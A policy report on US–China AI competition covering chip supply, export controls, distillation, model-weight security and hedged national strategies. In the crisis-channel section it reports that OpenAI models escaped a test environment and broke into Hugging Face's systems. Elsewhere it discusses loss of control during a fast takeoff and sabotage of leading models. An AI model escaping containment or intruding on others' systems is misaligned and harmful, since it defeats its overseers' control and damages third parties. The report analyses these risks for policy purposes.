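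Figures for China's total chip output are hard to reconcile. Huawei planned to make 750,000 chips in 2026 and its rival Cambricon planned 500,000, for a total of 1.25 million. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that one million H200s would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year, which puts Chinese output at roughly 250,000 H200s' worth. Both figures can be right only if the average Chinese chip has about a fifth of an H200's computing power. Otherwise, the companies were planning to make more than IFP thought they could.

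China's chip production is limited partly because its factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. They use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which spoils more chips and raises the cost. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese manufacturer makes this memory in volume yet. Huawei ships its own but does not name the source.

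Huawei is moving quickly all the same. In September it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also makes up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity. China can supply the extra power, since it added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025.

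### H200s and rented chips

Chinese companies have two legal ways to get better chips than Huawei's. They can import the ones Washington allows, or use chips in other countries.

The January 2026 rule caps exports to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Based on past sales, IFP calculates that this would let Nvidia sell China about 790,000 H200s, and that the limit for all eligible chips is probably no higher than one million. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, at around $27,000 each. IFP estimates that those orders would provide about as much compute as one lab the size of OpenAI has, so a million H200s would give China at most about half that.

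How much H200 sales to China would hurt American customers depends on whether Nvidia already has the chips. It had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and IFP found little public evidence that selling those would deprive American buyers. But an H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia's newer B200 uses eight of the same kind, so making 100,000 new H200s could delay 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is much faster, the United States would lose 1.7 units of computing power for each unit China gained.

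IFP presents this as an upper limit because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase supply. At that rate, the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia had made for China by early March would displace at most about 190,000 B200s. American laboratories have so much more compute that the loss would affect them less than the gain would help China. The sales therefore mainly speed up China, even though the US loses more compute per chip sold than China gains.

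Rented and foreign-based chips, many of them in Malaysia, matter at least as much. According to The Business Times, The New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. Since the November rule on remote access, Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% in less than a month, which might reflect lost Chinese demand, though a change that small could have other causes.

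Z.ai had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026. A person familiar with the matter said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These accounts are forecasts from anonymous sources, made within weeks of the rule taking effect, but they suggest that the companies were using foreign compute for training as well as for serving customers abroad.

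### The strategy in three futures

The same three scenarios used earlier for American strategies give very different results for China's.

| Part of the strategy | Gradual, easy copying | Gradual, hard copying | Fast takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Plus | Pays off over many years | Still useful with older models | Mostly too slow |
| Cheap open-weight models | Win customers on price | Lose customers who need the best | Matter little |
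| Exported infrastructure | Builds lasting ties | Limited by weaker models and chips | Matters little |
| Fast following | Gets most of the benefit at low cost | Falls further behind | Could fail completely |
| Home-made chips | Protect against controls | Protect against controls | Help only if already in place |

If progress is gradual and copying is easy, being six months behind does China little harm. Its companies can skip many of the leaders' expensive mistakes, and its factories and hospitals have years to learn to use the results. Even in this scenario, its models are not always cheaper. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

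If copying is hard, China has to rely on its own research. Chan points to real Chinese advances in making models efficient, and AI Plus does not need the newest model to inspect parts on an assembly line. China would lose out in areas where a slightly better model wins, such as cyberattacks or winning over demanding foreign customers.

A fast takeoff is the worst case for China. At the twentyfold speed-up that Erdil described, a lag of two months would equal more than three years of ordinary progress, and a lag of eight months would equal 13. China could steal the leading model's weights or turn its own inference chips over to research, but with about a tenth of the world's AI compute, it could still run far fewer AI researchers than the United States.

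Chip self-sufficiency protects China from controls in all three scenarios, but it costs performance now. A rough calculation, with **invented growth rates**, shows when it might pay off. Suppose China makes 250,000 H200s' worth of chips in the first year. If it refuses to import any, its chipmakers keep all their customers and double output every year. If it buys a million H200s once, they lose sales and grow by only 50% a year. Its total stock of new chips, measured in H200s, would then be:

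- after two years, 750,000 without the imports and 1.6 million with them
- after four years, 3.75 million without the imports and 3 million with them

Refusing H200 chips benefits China in the fourth year. If a fast takeoff came after two years, China would face it with less than half the new compute it could have had. Beijing's caution therefore makes sense if it expects a long contest, but looks like a serious mistake if superintelligence is close.

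### What American choices change

American companies can partly control how easy their models are to copy. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' answers, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of this training, although analysts also credit Chinese gains in efficiency (Osmonbekov, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, 2026). One of The Business Times' sources said better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic are already part of the reason GLM-5.5 is late.

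They have not stopped Z.ai, though. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and which the company says matches models three or four times its size. Blocking distillation may slow Chinese laboratories for a while and push them towards methods Americans cannot block.

The amount of copying also matters if the United States wants to slow down for safety. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese laboratories can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from America through smuggling, distillation or theft. Nobody knows how much of their present pace comes from their own work, but if it is half and Washington blocks the rest, a six-month American lead would last through a 12-month pause. If they keep their full pace, the lead would last only six months.

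Export controls have probably sped up Chinese chipmaking, but how much is disputed. Chan describes the controls of October 2022 and 2023 as a shock that made self-sufficiency a national priority. Chinese laboratories that once bought from Nvidia now help Huawei and Cambricon improve their chips and software. But some of the recent growth would have happened without the controls. China founded its main chip manufacturers in the 1990s and 2000, and in 2014 it was already planning to lead every major part of the industry by 2030.

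Banning chip sales to China gives Huawei customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia, while banning sales of chipmaking machines limits how many of those customers Huawei can supply. Huawei admits it cannot meet demand, which suggests that the machine ban currently has the stronger effect. Washington could therefore relax the chip controls and keep the machine controls, and some supporters of the H200 decision hope this would keep China dependent on Nvidia.

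In the invented example, that would work if takeoff were more than about four years away. China would end the fifth year with 4.3 million H200s' worth of new chips instead of 7.75 million. But this result depends entirely on imports slowing Chinese chipmakers down. Beijing showed that it can ration imports to protect Huawei's sales when it made companies ask permission to buy H200s. If it lets in only the chips Huawei cannot supply, American sales would give Chinese laboratories more compute now without making China more dependent later.

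## Measures that pay off in nearly every scenario

Some measures may be worth taking before anyone knows how fast AI will advance or how easily rivals can copy it. A no-regret measure is worth taking in every scenario considered. A low-regret measure leaves a country only slightly worse off in its worst scenario, while a conditional one is worth taking only if a particular forecast comes true. Mazarr and Agachi end their survey of national strategies with several no-regret measures, and many other strategists make similar lists, though few measures fully qualify as no-regret.

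### Protecting model weights from theft

RAND grades AI security from 1 to 5, based on which attackers a system can probably withstand. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the best state hackers, and level 5 might stop most of their top-priority ones.

Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people that wants American laboratories to be able to adopt level 5. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security* that most frontier laboratories were between levels 2 and 3. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly level 3, so they could probably keep out a criminal gang but not a determined foreign intelligence service. They also made basic mistakes. In March 2026 Anthropic exposed information about its Mythos Preview model by misconfiguring its publishing software, and later that month it accidentally published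 the source code of its coding tool. Neither mistake exposed model weights.

One useful defence is to limit how much data can leave a data centre. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a thief can send out only 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, copying the model takes 100 days. Anthropic already enforces such a limit through its network, though level 4 requires hardware to enforce it.

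This does little to protect research methods, because a valuable one may be only a few lines of code. It is also awkward when a model serves customers, because the model's answers have to leave the building. Thiergart considers it an open question whether a level 5 laboratory could serve customers at all.

Securing model weights is most valuable in a fast takeoff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as expecting to need protection from state hackers, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". Security is also valuable if progress is gradual and copying is hard, because theft would then be a rival's best shortcut. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage.

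Securing model weights is less useful when a rival can easily copy a model by training on its answers, because the rival then has little need for the weights. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) wrote that the six Chinese companies accused of such copying had extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that this was at the core of their development strategy.

Thiergart replies that security still matters after a rival has caught up, because the rival might sabotage the leader. If AI were doing most AI research, the leader could lose weeks to a hidden fault in a model or its training data and never make them up. This argument is strong in a fast takeoff but weaker in a gradual competition, where the leader would probably have time to repair the damage.

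Much of the downside of tighter security is slower work. Thiergart thinks that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and that government security clearances take too long. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests first securing the internal models that are more dangerous than anything the company has released, such as versions without safeguards. Raising security for those models to level 4 is low-regret, but requiring level 5 for every model makes sense only if a fast takeoff is fairly likely. Still, because buildings and hardware take years to replace, it is sensible to design new data centres so that they could later reach level 5.

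### Expanding power supply and the grid

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with the United States and its main partners at eight layers of technology, from minerals to apps. The study estimates that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of AI data centres, more than twice the American figure. Much of that electricity would come from coal plants that now run less than half the time.

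Huawei's systems need about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so China's 280 gigawatts would support about as much computing as 110 gigawatts powering Nvidia systems. That would still be enough to match the United States if China had the chips. Goujon and colleagues expect China to be able to make the processors for between 1.2 million and just over 6 million Huawei AI chips in 2027, though a shortage of high-bandwidth memory may keep the number of finished chips lower. If each chip and its share of the cooling and networking draws two kilowatts, 6 million chips need only 12 gigawatts, so China would run out of chips long before it ran out of power.

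The United States has the opposite problem, and waiting for power is expensive. If the largest American site known to Epoch AI, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s, draws one gigawatt and pays $80 per megawatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $700 million a year. Its computing would bring in about $9 billion a year at the lower rental price used earlier. A company that waits a year for a grid connection therefore loses far more than it could save by finding cheaper power.

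The cheapest remedies for the power shortage are faster permits, faster grid connections and more flexible use of existing power stations. They are worthwhile in nearly every scenario because new factories and electric vehicles need the grid too. The government could have started sooner. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small office tracking the growth of AI computing would have foreseen the shortage years earlier.

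New power stations are riskier. They help in either kind of gradual progress, because running models for customers takes power constantly. In a fast takeoff, only the power already connected counts, so a reactor that opens in 2034 would not help with a takeoff in 2029. New stations would also be less useful if the AI boom ended. In the worse of Goujon and colleagues' two scenarios for 2035, a slowdown in AI spending leaves advanced energy projects stranded halfway through development.

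### Government capacity to evaluate frontier models

The US government can already test models competently, as CAISI's work on Chinese models shows. It knows less about the strongest American models, because developers preview their models for it voluntarily and may leave out those they keep for internal research.

Companies can't fill this gap themselves. CNAS (2025) argues that they lack the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the country. The America First Policy Institute reaches a similar conclusion and identifies federal pay, which tops out at around $250,000, as an obstacle. Paying 200 specialists $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, a small sum given the importance of the decisions they would inform.

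Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which China might reach AGI first, wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether that would give China a lasting advantage. Their own guesses affected how seriously they considered responses that could make a crisis more dangerous.

The invented payoffs for a sprint, full export and a hedge illustrate what good information might be worth. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 30% and the two gradual scenarios are equally likely. The hedge has the highest expected payoff, almost 70. A government that knew whether takeoff would be fast could sprint if it was and export fully if it wasn't, for an expected payoff of about 81.

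Real evaluators make mistakes. If they were right 80% of the time in either case, the expected payoff would be about 73. If they were right less than about two thirds of the time, this kind of forecasting would have no value, because their reports would never justify abandoning the hedge.

When models are hard to copy, evaluators can also identify which ones are worth withholding, and when copying is easy, they can tell hospitals and banks what attackers will soon be able to download. Evaluation capacity is therefore one of the best candidates for a no-regret move. It is less useful when nobody acts on the findings, as happened with the decade of warnings about India's reactor, or when a takeoff happens inside a company that doesn't let evaluators in.

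### Enforcing export controls and tracking chips

Officials can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres, because the signal has to go there and back. That rules out China but not Malaysia. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could answer for it.

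The check needs little more than software and trusted computers in a few cities, so it should be cheap. However, it shows only where a chip is, not who is using it. The Nvidia chips that Alibaba reportedly used in Malaysia would have passed. Officials would still have to investigate customers and owners.

Tracking chips is most useful in a fast takeoff, provided it starts early enough to keep them from reaching China before the takeoff begins. It also helps if progress is gradual and copying is hard, because it protects America's growing lead in computing. According to Goujon and colleagues, American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Tracking achieves less if copying is easy or if China learns to make enough good chips of its own, but even then, enforcing existing rules does little harm. New restrictions are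 riskier because China may retaliate.

### Domestic and public-sector adoption

The benefits of domestic AI adoption come slowly. The Tony Blair Institute's *The US AI Opportunity* explains that government agencies need trained staff, secure and compatible data systems, clear rules and faster purchasing before they can use AI well. Most of this would improve public services even if AI stopped advancing. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre propose tax credits and grants for AI and robots in American manufacturing, where China is ahead, and funding to retrain displaced workers.

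Adopting AI quickly but carelessly can leave a country worse off than adopting it later with more care. Jackson cites a survey in which only one in five companies had a mature system for governing AI agents. Suppose one country adopts AI immediately, gaining 10 a year but losing 5 a year to accidents. Another starts two years later, also gains 10 a year, and loses only 2. By the end of the sixth year, the second country is ahead, 32 to 30.

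Adopting AI pays off in both gradual-progress scenarios but is less useful in a fast takeoff, which would not allow the six years it takes. It is still low-regret if agencies start with work that better records and trained staff would improve anyway.

Finding out which models the country already uses is cheaper still. American businesses use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The committee compares this to Huawei's network equipment, which small carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked well, even after a congressional report warned about it in 2012. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions. A register of the AI models in power grids, hospitals and other essential services would be useful in every scenario.

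### Cyber and biological defence

An electricity company that can still run its grid by hand is better prepared for a bad software update, a foreign attack or a misbehaving AI agent. Jackson emphasises that it can also respond before it knows which of these it is facing. Better biological defences help against natural epidemics even if AI never helps anyone make a pathogen.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Operators can't count on installing a fix that quickly, so they also need ways to disconnect the affected systems and keep essential services going.

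These defences matter most when copying is easy, because many more people can get a dangerous model. Weight security is least useful in that scenario, so the two complement each other. In a fast takeoff, attackers might overwhelm any defence prepared with older technology, though it could still delay them.

Keeping manual back-ups means paying for staff and equipment that automation was supposed to replace. Companies may also underinvest because a poorly protected supplier could expose them anyway. Jackson considers cooperation between companies and leadership from government as possible solutions. The case for public spending is strongest for disease surveillance and other measures that already have an everyday use.

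### Research talent

American laboratories rely heavily on foreign-born researchers, and visas are among the cheapest ways to recruit more. More computing power also attracts them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's talent gap came from its shortage of compute. Goujon and colleagues explain that a laboratory with few chips can run few experiments, so it trains fewer good researchers, and that many researchers prefer to work where chips are plentiful.

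Openness carries a security risk. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design, but still thinks the United States should welcome anyone who wants to help and can pass a new, faster security check.

Recruiting talent is a low-regret measure. If progress is gradual, a good researcher may contribute for decades, whether or not copying is easy. In a fast takeoff, students who arrive now may not finish their training in time, and AI systems will be doing more of the research, but losing experienced staff just before the takeoff could do serious harm.

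### Pax Silica and allied supply chains

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. It is a non-binding agreement with partners including Japan, South Korea and Australia to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres.

China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials that Goujon and colleagues discuss. One example is germanium, which is used in optical fibre. China produces about 79% of the germanium, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary rack. Robots are even more exposed. Morgan Stanley estimated that replacing all the Chinese parts in a Tesla humanoid robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000.

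A germanium stockpile would help in a crisis next year, and it should be cheap because the world uses little germanium. Rare-earth mines outside China, by contrast, take about eight years to open, so one started now would be ready around 2034. It would probably also need guaranteed buyers or a minimum price, because Chinese producers could undercut it.

Stockpiles are therefore low-regret. New mines would open too late to help in a fast takeoff, but they would be useful in a long competition, particularly if copying is easy and the advantage goes to whoever can build the most devices. They pay off less if relations with China improve and buyers return to cheaper suppliers. The Pax Silica declaration costs little, but it achieves little unless its members also spend money.

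### A crisis channel with China

In 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, according to Goujon and colleagues. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. A crisis channel would let Washington explain what had happened and what it was doing to stop it. Kahl and Mitre propose starting with an exchange of information about AI incidents and safety methods.

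A communication channel between rival governments costs almost nothing. It would be most valuable in a fast takeoff, when each government would have strong reasons to fear the other and little time to check. It also helps if progress is gradual, especially if AI systems are easy to copy and criminals in either country can use them to attack both. It works poorly if nobody answers or if officials believe false reassurances. Neither government should regret opening the channel, as long as neither has to make concessions to do so.

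### Where RAND and Rhodium disagree

Jackson emphasises measures a country can take on its own, down to having individuals keep some money where an AI agent can't reach it. Goujon and colleagues think the United States alone can't match China's production and market. They want partners to combine their demand, exclude Chinese suppliers from sensitive networks and agree on joint retaliation if China cuts off key materials. They would also negotiate with China from a position of strength, after the partners had secured their own networks, whereas Kahl and Mitre would seek limited cooperation with China now.

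These differences arise partly because the writers plan for different futures. Goujon and colleagues describe two scenarios for 2035, neither with a fast takeoff, though they list self-improving AI as a development to watch. An alliance that takes a decade to build makes sense on that timetable. Jackson also sets the extreme outcomes aside, but many of the measures Jackson recommends could be ready within a year or two. Frelinger and Mueller explicitly plan for AGI whatever course it takes, which makes their goal of keeping options open easier to defend in a fast takeoff.

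RAND has the better case on timing, because a crisis channel or a manual back-up can be useful long before an alliance is ready. Rhodium is right that the United States will need its partners for minerals and power equipment.

### Sorting the measures

These ratings are rough judgements of each measure's value compared with doing nothing.

| Measure | Fast takeoff | Gradual, hard copying | Gradual, easy copying |
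| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **No-regret** | | | |
| Fixing basic security mistakes | High | High | Some |
| Faster permits and grid connections | Some | High | High |
| A well-paid government testing office | High | High | Some |
| Disease surveillance and defence of essential services | Some | Some | High |
| A register of AI models in essential services | Some | Some | High |
| A crisis channel with China | High | Some | Some |
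| **Low-regret** | | | |
| Level 4 security for the most dangerous internal models | High | High | Low |
| Chip tracking and enforcement of existing rules | High | High | Low |
| Public-sector adoption | Low | High | High |
| Recruiting researchers | Low | High | Some |
| Stockpiles of critical materials | Some | Some | Some |
| **Conditional** | | | |
| Level 5 security for every model | High | Some | Low |
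| Power stations built only for data centres | Low, unless finished in time | High | High |
| Subsidised mines outside China | Low | Some | High |
| Tighter controls on chipmaking machines | Some | High | Low |

### Objections to the idea of no-regret moves

A measure that pays off in every scenario is still a mistake if it uses people who could have achieved more elsewhere. Skilled staff may be scarcer than money. The engineers who know how to stop state hackers could protect AI laboratories, hospitals or the power grid, but there are too few of them to do all three at once. Officials should therefore compare measures with one another before calling any of them no-regret.

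A measure that is easy for one country to adopt may also provoke another. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium after the United States tightened its chip controls. In August 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would press Dutch and Japanese companies to stop servicing restricted machines in Chinese chip factories. Goujon and colleagues think China could respond by withholding tungsten, molybdenum or magnets that the makers of those machines need. In September China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The American government would lose little by passing the MATCH Act, but retaliation would hurt manufacturers in several countries.

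Defensive measures are usually safer, but not always. Tools that find flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy includes new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, which the adversary might see as preparation for an attack. Even good weight security could lead a country that was losing a fast takeoff to sabotage the leading model because it could no longer steal it. Leaving the weights exposed would be worse, so this risk is a reason to protect data centres against sabotage as well.

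People who expect different scenarios may also seem to agree only because a measure is worded vaguely. Almost everyone supports "secure AI" and "resilient supply chains", but they start to disagree when someone names an amount, a deadline and who will pay. A laboratory might agree to protect its unreleased models at level 4 by next summer but refuse to move every model to level 5 if that meant cutting off its customers. Officials who recorded this position as support for "strong model security" would be treating level 5, a conditional measure, as a no-regret one.

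## Combinations that work only if a forecast comes true

Two measures in a national strategy can each make sense alone but keep each other from working. A strategy made of sensible measures can also depend on a single forecast that nobody has examined.

### Measures that defeat each other

A promise of reliable access conflicts with keeping the power to cut partners off suddenly. In the earlier example, the health ministry buys a standby system once it puts the yearly chance of a cut-off above 8%. American promises are supposed to keep its estimate below that level, but every threat raises it. American officials can also raise the estimate without threatening anyone abroad. In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering, said that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in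 line*). If the controls were used that way, a foreign hospital might lose its service because of a dispute between Washington and an American company, and no concession by its own government would help.

Exporting large clusters conflicts with relying on a lead in compute. Under the eight-month rule of thumb, each doubling of a partner's largest cluster brings the partner eight months closer to the American frontier. A partner whose largest cluster is a tenth the size of the largest American one is about 27 months behind. Two sales that each doubled the partner's cluster would cut that gap to about 11 months, so officials could approve both as harmless and still give up more than half of the lead.

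Publishing near-frontier weights conflicts with restricting closed models. In the earlier invented example, a ban on foreign users gained the United States $9 billion if rivals needed twelve months to catch up, and nothing if they needed three. The ban would also gain nothing if another American company published an equally good open model after three months. Federal policy allows this, because the government's unpublished framework for reviewing new models explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once they are out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government could avoid the conflict by testing open and closed models for the same dangerous abilities before release.

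### Three camps and the risks they accept

*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) divides the American debate into three camps. Sprinters expect AGI soon and think that whoever gets it first will have a lasting advantage. Marathoners expect AI to spread unevenly, one sector at a time. Sceptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and worry about building too much.

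Sprinters would put AI ahead of every other long-term defence investment, which might mean scrapping a new fighter jet or submarine. If AGI did not arrive, the United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China strengthened its industries. Sceptics would avoid that waste, but they can do little to hedge except watch for signs that they are wrong. Catching up might then cost them more than either of the other camps would have spent.

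Webster suggests that sprinters could limit their losses by sharing costs with allies, loosening chip controls on the Middle East and building data centres abroad. But Webster admits that this could give Chinese companies access to advanced chips, which would weaken the lead that the spending was meant to secure.

Webster prefers the marathon because it lets the government scale its efforts up or down, but this works only if there is time to adjust. Webster wrote in August 2025 that AGI looked unlikely in the near term, and many forecasts have shortened since. A government that waited for a fast takeoff to begin could not build the power supply for a sprint before the takeoff ended. Webster would allow some early preparation, such as laying the groundwork for a very large data-centre campus, which makes the marathon more like the hedge.

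### What each package assumes

These four packages combine measures from earlier sections.

| Package | Timelines and takeoff | Copying | Partner trust | Assumption that does most of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-led sprint | Early AGI, then a fast takeoff | Hard to copy or steal | Matters little | AI advances too fast for rivals to respond |
| Near-unrestricted exports | Late or gradual | Easy, so there is little to protect | Buyers stay with American technology | No fast takeoff while exported chips are still useful |
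| Fast following with open release | Gradual | Stays easy | Matters little | Other countries' advances stay quick to copy |
| Hedge | Any | Hard enough to make withholding worthwhile | Partners accept access that Washington can withdraw | Washington cuts access quickly in an emergency and rarely otherwise |

### A state-led sprint to superintelligence

In 2024 the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to build it depends on superintelligence giving the first country to develop it a decisive military advantage. That would require a very rapid leap in capability and a way to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. If capability rose gradually, other countries could build their own systems and stay roughly level.

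Partner trust matters little in this plan. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a government expecting a decisive military advantage will also guard its models from third countries, which might smuggle chips or be easier to spy on.

If the leap is not rapid, the United States ends up with an expensive programme and neglected armed forces, which is Webster's bad outcome. Any lead might also be short. Graylin points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Supporters of a sprint have to explain how they would turn a lead into lasting security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions what a decisive advantage would look like and how intelligent an AI would have to be to provide it.

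The sprint is dangerous even if its main assumption is true. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival who also expected a rapid leap would see the American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack before the project was finished. Developers are also most likely to lose control of the system during a rapid leap. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think such a project would be relatively easy to sabotage, by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

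Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would attack. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, though the risk would grow if either country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also doubt that China is racing now, so an American sprint might prompt it to start.

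Leopold Aschenbrenner replied in the 2024 memo that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down and use part of that lead for safety work. This is a good reason to want a lead, but officials who had used fear of China to justify the sprint would find it hard to slow down while China was catching up.

### Near-unrestricted exports

Selling advanced chips and models to almost everyone is a bet that there will be no fast takeoff while the exported chips are still useful. Chips age quickly, but each new sale extends the period of risk. Suppose the United States exports the same number of chips each year, and each chip stays useful for four years. If officials see a takeoff coming and stop exports a year before it begins, foreigners will still have three quarters of the chips they would otherwise have had. Stopping exports is therefore a good remedy only with several years' warning. With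 less warning, some buyers could use their chips to compete with American laboratories during the takeoff.

Supporters of exports also assume that buyers will come to depend on American technology. In April 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In July Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases of H200 chips. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reported that analysts saw the purchases as a temporary way to ease a shortage of training compute while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency.

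Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation (Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). At about $27,000 each, that would be roughly 90,000 H200s, around a ninth of the number IFP calculated the January rule would allow. China got some useful compute, but Beijing's limits and the sudden stop make lasting dependence on US chips unlikely. Dependence is more plausible in countries without their own chip industry.

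### Fast following with open release

A fast follower lets others pay for the most expensive research, copies what works and publishes its own models to attract users. This combination needs less trust from partners than the others because nobody can withdraw a model once partners have downloaded it.

It fails if copying becomes hard or takeoff is fast, for the same reasons as China's version. Sullivan and Feldman warn that even when copying is easy, letting a rival reach superintelligence first would leave the United States vulnerable for a time.

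The United States also has nobody to follow currently. If its labs slowed, Chinese companies might take the lead, and Beijing is already considering keeping China's most sensitive models within the country. Sullivan and Feldman expect investors to spend too little on the frontier if rivals can easily copy the results, so there would be fewer advances to copy if many countries chose to follow.

American companies would probably keep pushing the frontier whatever the government preferred, so Washington could pay for good open models and leave the frontier to those companies. That is much safer, because the companies' lead would protect the country if copying became harder.

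### How much failure the hedge can absorb

Under the hedge, the United States keeps frontier clusters at home, sells inference from American-operated data centres abroad and withholds the strongest models only under published rules. If the government reacts too slowly, or a host country seizes the machines, the result resembles unrestricted exports. Customers leave if the government cuts them off too readily, and the country then loses the export income and influence that made the hedge better than a sprint.

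The invented payoffs used earlier show how these failures add up. If the two gradual scenarios are equally likely, the hedge can have the highest expected payoff only if its payoffs in the three scenarios fall by less than 25 points in total. It can still have the highest expected payoff if a slow response lowers its payoff in a fast takeoff by 15 points, or if a loss of customers lowers its payoff by 15 points when copying is easy. If both happen, the sprint or full export has a higher expected payoff whatever the chance of a fast takeoff, which an official who tested each assumption separately would miss.

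RAND's Freedom of Action strategy, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, also involves spending money now to keep options open. It includes ready-made crisis plans and tools for locating advanced computing, both of which would help the government respond faster.

### Rules that partners can plan around

Partners would find the hedge more acceptable if they knew when Washington might withhold a model. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the government's framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The government could publish a threshold, like the one Mayer Brown suggests, without revealing the detailed tests, which Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* would let officials keep secret.

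Partners would also lose less if cut-offs came in stages. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes matching the remedy to the danger:

- a patch and monitoring for a narrow flaw
- narrower access and more logging for a moderate risk of misuse
- temporary restrictions for a dangerous ability with weak safeguards
- an emergency order only for an acute threat to national security

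This is much easier if an American company operates the data centre, because it can restrict one customer or one ability at a time.

Exemptions for named partners could build on an existing network of ten governments that evaluate AI. Rasser would add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan to this network. Members would first recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree on common tests and, much later, align their export controls. But each exemption adds places from which someone could steal or misuse a model, so partners would have to keep meeting security standards.

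The most useful promise the United States could make to named partners would be not to switch off a model already in service unless that model proved dangerous. It would reserve the right to withhold later models. A hospital mainly needs the model it already uses, while in a fast takeoff Washington would mainly want to protect its newest one, so this promise would remove much of the conflict between reliable access and sudden cut-offs. But partners would still lack the newest cyber defences when they might need them most.

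### When rules are too slow

Such promises could prevent the government from acting quickly when it needs to. Rasser's emergency procedure begins with a 72-hour review, followed by a temporary order and a written decision within 30 days. At the twentyfold speed-up Erdil described, 72 hours would equal two months of ordinary progress, and 30 days would equal about 20 months. Three days may also be long enough for a rival to collect a large number of answers from a model. And if the government published exact thresholds, a customer could stay just below them.

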